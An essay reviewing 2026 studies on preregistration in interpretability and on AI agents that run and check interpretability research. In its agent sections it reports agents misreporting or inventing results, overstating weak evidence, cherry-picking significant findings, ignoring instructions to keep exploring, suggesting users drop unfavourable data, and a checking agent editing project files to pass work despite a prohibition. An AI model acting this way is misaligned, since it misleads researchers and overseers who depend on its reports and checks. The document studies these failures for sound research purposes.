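- **Exploratory:** the result comes from earlier data, on which Modgil could try things and adjust them.
- **Post hoc:** Modgil chose the analysis or interpretation after seeing the results it concerns, even if those results came from sealed data.

The first study tested whether a network trained to predict the flow organizes its activations around physical quantities. One of these was enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid swirls. A probe recovered it from the activations with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. An untrained network scored only 0.73, but two other controls scored higher than the main network, with 0.96 for a network trained on made-up dynamics and 0.97 for one that only ever saw single frames. The main network failed all three of Modgil's criteria, so the verdict was "not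 supported".

One of those criteria required a large enough improvement over the untrained network on three of five quantities, including one that describes the geometry of the flow. The network improved enough on three quantities, but the geometric one was not among them. Without the geometric requirement, the verdict would have been "partially supported", but the network trained on made-up dynamics would also have passed. Modgil had added the requirement before training any of the networks, when nobody could know which verdict it would affect.

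The second study concerned prominence. A quantity is prominent if it dominates the directions in a network's activations that a researcher can find without labeled examples. Modgil predicted that enstrophy would be prominent in networks trained to reproduce the flow, and it was, by a wide margin. Modgil also predicted that adding VICReg, a training penalty that keeps activations varied and uncorrelated, would reduce enstrophy's prominence by at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prominence fell by 0.338 in one type of network but only 0.149 in the other, so the verdict was "partially supported".

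In the third study, Modgil tried to build networks with "dials", directions along which a user can change one property of the output. A dial for the overall strength of the flow worked in all five new networks, but one that shifts energy between large and small swirls worked in only three. Modgil had required four, so the verdict was again "partially supported".

Modgil later noticed that a second way of finding the swirl dial worked in the two networks where the main method had failed, so at least one method worked in each of the five networks. Modgil labeled this observation post hoc and did not count it toward the verdict, because counting it would allow two attempts per network. If each method had an independent 60% chance of working in any one network, the chance of success in at least four of five networks would be about 34% with one method and about 82% with two.

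The finding in the study's title comes mainly from exploratory work. In 21 earlier networks, Modgil found directions that predicted the balance of large and small swirls with correlations of 0.97–0.99, but moving the activations along such a direction barely changed the output.

### Why testing needs new networks

In Modgil's second study, testing on sealed data without also training new networks would have led to the wrong conclusion. For the final test of the training penalty, Modgil trained three new networks of each kind with fresh seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting weights. Modgil also ran the test on the networks from the exploratory phase, using the same sealed data. Prominence fell by 0.149 in the new networks, which failed the test, and by 0.262 in the old ones, which would have passed.

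The data were identical, so the difference came from the networks. Modgil had formed the hypothesis because it held in the old networks, so the effect was likely to shrink in new ones, just as the strongest associations in a genome-wide scan tend to shrink when retested. The 95% interval for the new networks, 0.105 to 0.193, allowed for variation between test flows but not between training runs, so it overstated the result's precision.

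A claim about one trained network, such as GPT-2 small, can be tested with new prompts alone. A claim about what a training method produces needs newly trained networks, and a claim about language models in general needs other models and other text. Rerunning the same network on the same prompts tests very little, because the activations will be practically the same.

Li and Sreedhar tested their finding on new kinds of sentences and on public language models. As predicted, smaller Pythia models lost the pronoun rule more completely, and models with at least 410 million parameters did not lose it. But Li and Sreedhar used the same three seeds in all their own experiments, and Modgil's result shows that results from three seeds can be misleading, so testing the 18 models they have not yet examined will be an important check.

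### Unrecorded pilots

An interpretability researcher could secretly try dozens of versions of an experiment, then preregister the one that worked. Li and Sreedhar can train one of their models in about half an hour, and many experiments on a finished model take seconds. Running a secret pilot is harder in psychology because the researcher has to find participants.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much preregistration could matter in experiments on model behavior. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls an estimate toward it. The 2,430 versions of the experiment differed in choices such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Interpretability researchers have similar freedom, for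 example in how they ablate a circuit.

Vaccaro quotes economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary because researchers can afford to keep trying versions until one works. The proposed template asks researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

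Vaccaro's argument is stronger, but the remedy depends on honesty and good records. Modgil disclosed about 70 early pilots, but nobody can reproduce them from the released code. The preregistrations for both 2026 studies were also in repositories that the researchers controlled. An independent registry, which Vaccaro recommends, would give stronger evidence of when the researchers made their predictions, though not of what they had tried before. A stricter solution would be for someone else to hold the test data or train the new networks.

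### Does preregistration make weak ideas look rigorous?

A preregistered test can be too easy. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical thresholds in advance for an explanation of a small transformer. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of removing each part. But the method of prediction was mathematically equivalent to the measurement, so the explanation was almost certain to pass, as McCann acknowledges. Twelve of Li and Sreedhar's preregistered predictions failed, which is better evidence that their tests were demanding than preregistration alone.

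A demanding test can still rely on a poor concept. A preregistered experiment with photographs of dogs would probably have confirmed the "dog neuron" label in InceptionV1 that Cammarata now rejects. Mapping the neurons' responses more widely first, as Feest and Devezer advise, would have been more useful.

Preregistration also cannot fix an ambiguous design. Modgil's training penalty made some networks about 25 times worse at reproducing the flow, so the loss of prominence might come from poorer reproduction rather than from a direct effect of the penalty on how the network arranges information. Modgil says the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

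Vaccaro's main evidence that preregistration works comes from psychology, where preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less bias would produce this pattern, but researchers may also be more likely to preregister when they are unsure of the outcome.

### The cost to fast work

These projects were quick even with preregistration. Modgil's three studies took about two weeks and 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card. The final test of the dials took about 9 of those hours, after about 18 hours of exploratory work on the design. Li and Sreedhar spent about 8 of their 36 training hours on the models they have not yet examined. These figures exclude the time people spent writing rules and checking code.

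A team can lose more by registering too early. Li and Sreedhar committed to a counting program before they knew whether it worked on web text. A short exploratory check of its output could have exposed the fault without revealing which rules survived. The best time to register is probably after researchers have tested their instruments but before they have seen the results they will use those instruments to evaluate.

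Some critics also worry that compulsory preregistration would discourage unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore as long as they label the work as exploratory. Both 2026 studies support this, since Li and Sreedhar had not predicted the attention head they found, and Modgil had not predicted the unsteerable directions. The reply is weaker if reviewers treat the exploratory label as a sign of inferior work, which is why Herrmann and colleagues want conferences to value such research for its own sake.

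Costs would be higher for large models. A company cannot afford to train three new copies of its best model to check one finding. It would have to rely on new prompts, later versions of the model or smaller relatives, none of which would show how much the finding depends on the random start. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, preregistered a test on a language model with about two billion parameters and found the reverse of the prediction, but this is a single study by an independent researcher. None of these studies comes from a large AI laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how often researchers there fix their predictions in advance.

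## AI agents that explore models

Experiments on a network take much less human time when an AI agent runs them. An agent is a language model that can use software tools, read the results and decide what to do next. An interpretability agent does this to study another model. Such agents produced Goodfire's neuron descriptions. In 2026 several groups measured how well these agents explore and how carefully they test what they find.

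### From a hypothesis to a revised hypothesis

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system of four specialized agents, all of which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the published case studies. A person gives the system a topic, and the agents then take turns:

1. The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, and a much larger one of papers from other fields, and proposes an explanation.
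2. The experiment agent chooses the data, the model and the method from a library of 32, which includes probes, ablation and activation patching. It makes a quick check before running the full experiment.
3. The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments. If they support the hypothesis, it repeats the test with other methods, data or models.
4. If the result is unreliable, the iteration agent decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment, with the help of a review by another model, GPT-5.4.

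The cycle ends when the conclusion passes or the budget for revisions runs out.

In one case study, a prompt tells a model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Some models then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked what James believes. Mechanist hypothesized that separate computations handle the two questions and interfere with each other. It ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B by their importance to each question, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off one of these heads reduced accuracy on what James believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 0.71. Switching off three others reduced accuracy on the facts from 0.78 to 0.21. Switching off random heads made little difference.

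Wang, Fang and colleagues call these "belief heads" and present the result as a theory of belief. Turning off random heads is a good control for whether the chosen heads matter, but it doesn't test whether "belief heads" is an accurate name for them. With the three heads off, accuracy on what James believes rose to 1.00. A model that repeated the city in the prompt would also be right about James and wrong about the facts. A prompt like "James lives in Los Angeles" could help separate the two explanations, because it mentions the city without attributing any belief about the final.

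*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a similar agent for explaining SAE features. The agent revises its hypotheses based on their scores and saves successful revisions as skills to use on later features. This could save time, but the agent would also save and reuse revisions that raise the score without improving the explanation.

### Agreement with published explanations

One way to evaluate an interpretability agent is to check whether it reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six published circuit analyses, including the one on Mary and John. The agent received a list of the parts in each circuit and had to work out what each part does. In every round it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, averaging 14.2 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's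 explanations matched the published ones.

The agent did fairly well, but so did a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one go. The score therefore did not reflect the agent's extra experiments.

Memorization may explain some of the agreement. Like GPT-5, Claude could describe the Mary-and-John circuit from memory. A reader of its analysis would have had little reason to suspect memorization, because Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task, had mostly avoided the published terms and had made mistakes. Without running experiments, Claude could also guess something close to the published algorithm for a task about objects in boxes.

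To test how much the Claude agent relied on evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent was using the evidence. Its accuracy may have held steady before that because it was also using memory, or because it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results.

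It can also be unclear whether an agent is wrong when its results disagree with a published explanation. An earlier study had labeled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. The researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

One proposed test of an agent's findings needs no published answer to compare against. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups of heads in the Mary-and-John circuit scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups scored −0.28. The test measures whether the heads in a group belong together, but the description of what they do could still be wrong.

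Wang, Fang and colleagues gave Mechanist the main claim from each of 16 recent papers and asked it to test the claim without seeing the paper or its code. Human experts rated its work at 83–92% on four aspects, including experimental design and use of data, higher than that of Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. Rating the method as well as the answer is an improvement over rating the answer alone. But all the claims came from published papers, so the test gives little evidence of how often Mechanist would confirm a false one. Adding some claims known to be false would fix this.

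### Reports that do not match the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) introduce MechEvalAgent, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Code and checks interpretability research. It compares a project's report with its plan, code and results, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether they hold for new data or models. They applied it to 30 projects. In ten of them, an agent had tried to replicate a known result. In another ten, an agent had explored an open question, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten.

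More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one inconsistency between the plan, code, results and conclusions. These figures overstate how many conclusions were wrong, because a project counted as failing if it failed a single item in any of three runs, and some failures were only code crashes.

Other failures were more serious. One research agent reported that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis about the Mary-and-John circuit. But the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one, by 4.2% of the full model's margin for the right name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a conclusion it had memorized. In a project on unanswerable questions, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts of the model. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without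 mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave a higher correlation, 0.72, so the omission looks more like carelessness than exaggeration.

Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that the experts had not found. It agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but versions that could not run the code or could read only the report agreed about 45% of the time on average. The experts were three of the study's authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer.

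Wrong numbers in an agent's report often come from elsewhere in its own files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers that agents had written on open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge passed only 21 of them on integrity, although a second judge was twice as lenient on a sample of 30. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching the files for the number would therefore miss most of these errors.

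In one case study in the paper on Mechanist, a "student" model trained on safe-looking answers from an unsafe "teacher" model gives unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory safety questions. The results section identifies the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B, but the appendix describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mismatch may be a writing error, but it matters because such experiments normally start the teacher and student from the same model.

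### Searching widely and testing carefully

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 20 search tasks, with three attempts at each task. The agents had to find which one of 131,072 SAE features best represented a given concept, such as cats or Portuguese text, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. They could write their own test sentences and see which features activated.

The final score averaged three measures: how prominent the feature was on suitable text, how well it distinguished suitable from unsuitable text, and how strongly it steered the model's output towards the concept. Features chosen by experts scored 85.56. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.82, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 less than a point behind.

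The agents came close to the experts at distinguishing text, with a best score of 92.91 against the experts' 98.92. They did much worse at steering, where the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.47 against the experts' 57.75. But the agents could only measure how features responded to text, so they could not test steering before choosing features. Some of the experts' features also came from public collections of features for steering. The gap is therefore weak evidence that agents would steer badly if they could experiment with steering.

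More exploration did not reliably produce a better score. Kimi K3 wrote an average of 39 test texts and tested 32 features per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 83 and tested 67, but finished sixth. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most texts, 115, and finished seventh. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of more exploration. However, the agents' records help explain the scores.

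When Claude Opus 5 looked for a cat feature, it found a candidate that responded to sentences about cats with a strength of about 33. It then tested "Copycat killer", which produced a response of 44. This showed that the feature detected the letters "cat", so Claude chose a better one. On the Portuguese task, Claude also wrote sensible comparisons, but it scored 13.9 after submitting a feature that had responded more strongly to its English sentence (4.50) than to its Portuguese one (3.81). Tan and colleagues conclude that designing good counterexamples and reading the results correctly mattered more than the amount of searching.

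### Giving up on ideas too quickly

In these tasks the agents knew what they were looking for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on how to detect that a model's data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors reviewed the papers it wrote and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

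Kirgis and colleagues found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, when its first method gave some basic positive results. It never tried its other two planned methods. The other agent used small experiments to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. It still had about 110 hours left. The researchers had told the agents to explore for longer, but the agents stopped following that instruction.

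Abandoning ideas too early is a different problem from false positives. If a small experiment has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops each idea after one failed experiment will discard four out of five good ideas. A time limit like Google DeepMind's would not have helped these agents, because they needed a reason to continue.

GPT-5.6 Sol had similar trouble with the second question. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different hypotheses. Still, two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The results don't cover Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, which the researchers planned to test next.

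### More hypotheses, more false positives

Suppose a researcher has time to test 20 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true hypothesis and a 5% chance of passing a false one. An agent then tests another 2,000 less promising hypotheses, of which only 1% are true.

| Stage | True findings expected | False positives expected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's 20 hypotheses | 8 | 0.5 |
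| Agent's 2,000 hypotheses | 16 | 99 |
| All positive results that pass a second test on new data | 19 | 5 |

False positives grow in proportion to the number of false hypotheses tested. Here the agent triples the number of true findings, but the share of positive results that are false rises from about 6% to 81%. A second test reduces that share to about 21%.

This assumes that readers know about all the tests, not only the result the agent chose to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result 54–98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests, but they had chosen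 which tests to count after seeing the data. The request encouraged the agents to search, and the data did not come from neural networks, but interpretability research involves much the same choice among many analyses.

Failed attempts can disappear without anyone deciding to hide them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons an agent discards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. A developer can likewise submit many papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

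*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a paper on product experiments, reports that the hours an analyst needed used to limit this kind of search. In some sessions, an agent helped people who wanted a positive result by suggesting that they leave out unfavorable days.

When experiments are easy to run, people should waste less time on ideas that fail, but they can end up spending more time checking results. The experts who worked with Bai and colleagues took an average of 2.2 hours to check each project. At that rate, checking the roughly 120 positive results in the example above would take about 270 hours. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to check an agent's project, so agents could do much of the checking if people can trust them with it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using agents mainly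 to look for experiments that would refute a hypothesis, because agents can already produce claims faster than scientists can verify them.

### Logs, new data and separate checks

A complete log should include the hypotheses an agent abandoned and link each number in its report to the run that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks such links. It approved 85 of the numbers that people had also traced, 78 of them correctly. Most of the numbers it could not approve were also traceable, so a number that fails the check needs a closer look but is not necessarily wrong.

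Held-out tests work only if the agent can't see them while it explores. Tan and colleagues hid their evaluation texts from the agents, and several features that the agents had selected for Portuguese did not respond to some of the hidden Portuguese sentences. A claim about how training works also needs to be tested on new networks, as Modgil's sealed-data study showed.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a helper agent invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to double-check, caught each error before the final draft. But checking agents can also make mistakes. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its access.

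Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of an agent's explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged. They also recommend testing the system on mechanisms people already understand, although the Mary-and-John circuit shows that these should not be famous.

Repeated verification can also let a false conclusion pass by chance. Suppose a checker wrongly approves false conclusions 10% of the time. If an agent revises and resubmits a false conclusion, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The log should therefore show how many attempts each conclusion needed.

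Researchers can also erase an agent's memory of a project and run it again, which allows a safeguard that would be hard to use with people. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data to see whether it chooses an analysis more often when the result looks good. Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.03, and on reruns it chooses the same analysis 80% of the time when the data give a p-value of 0.03 or lower, but 40% of the time overall. The corrected p-value is then 0.03 × (80 ÷ 40) = 0.06, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false positives close to 5%.

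The correction needs many reruns, and the agent has to choose the same analysis in enough of them to allow a comparison. An agent told to "find something interesting" may do something different every time, so the correction works best after exploration has narrowed the question.
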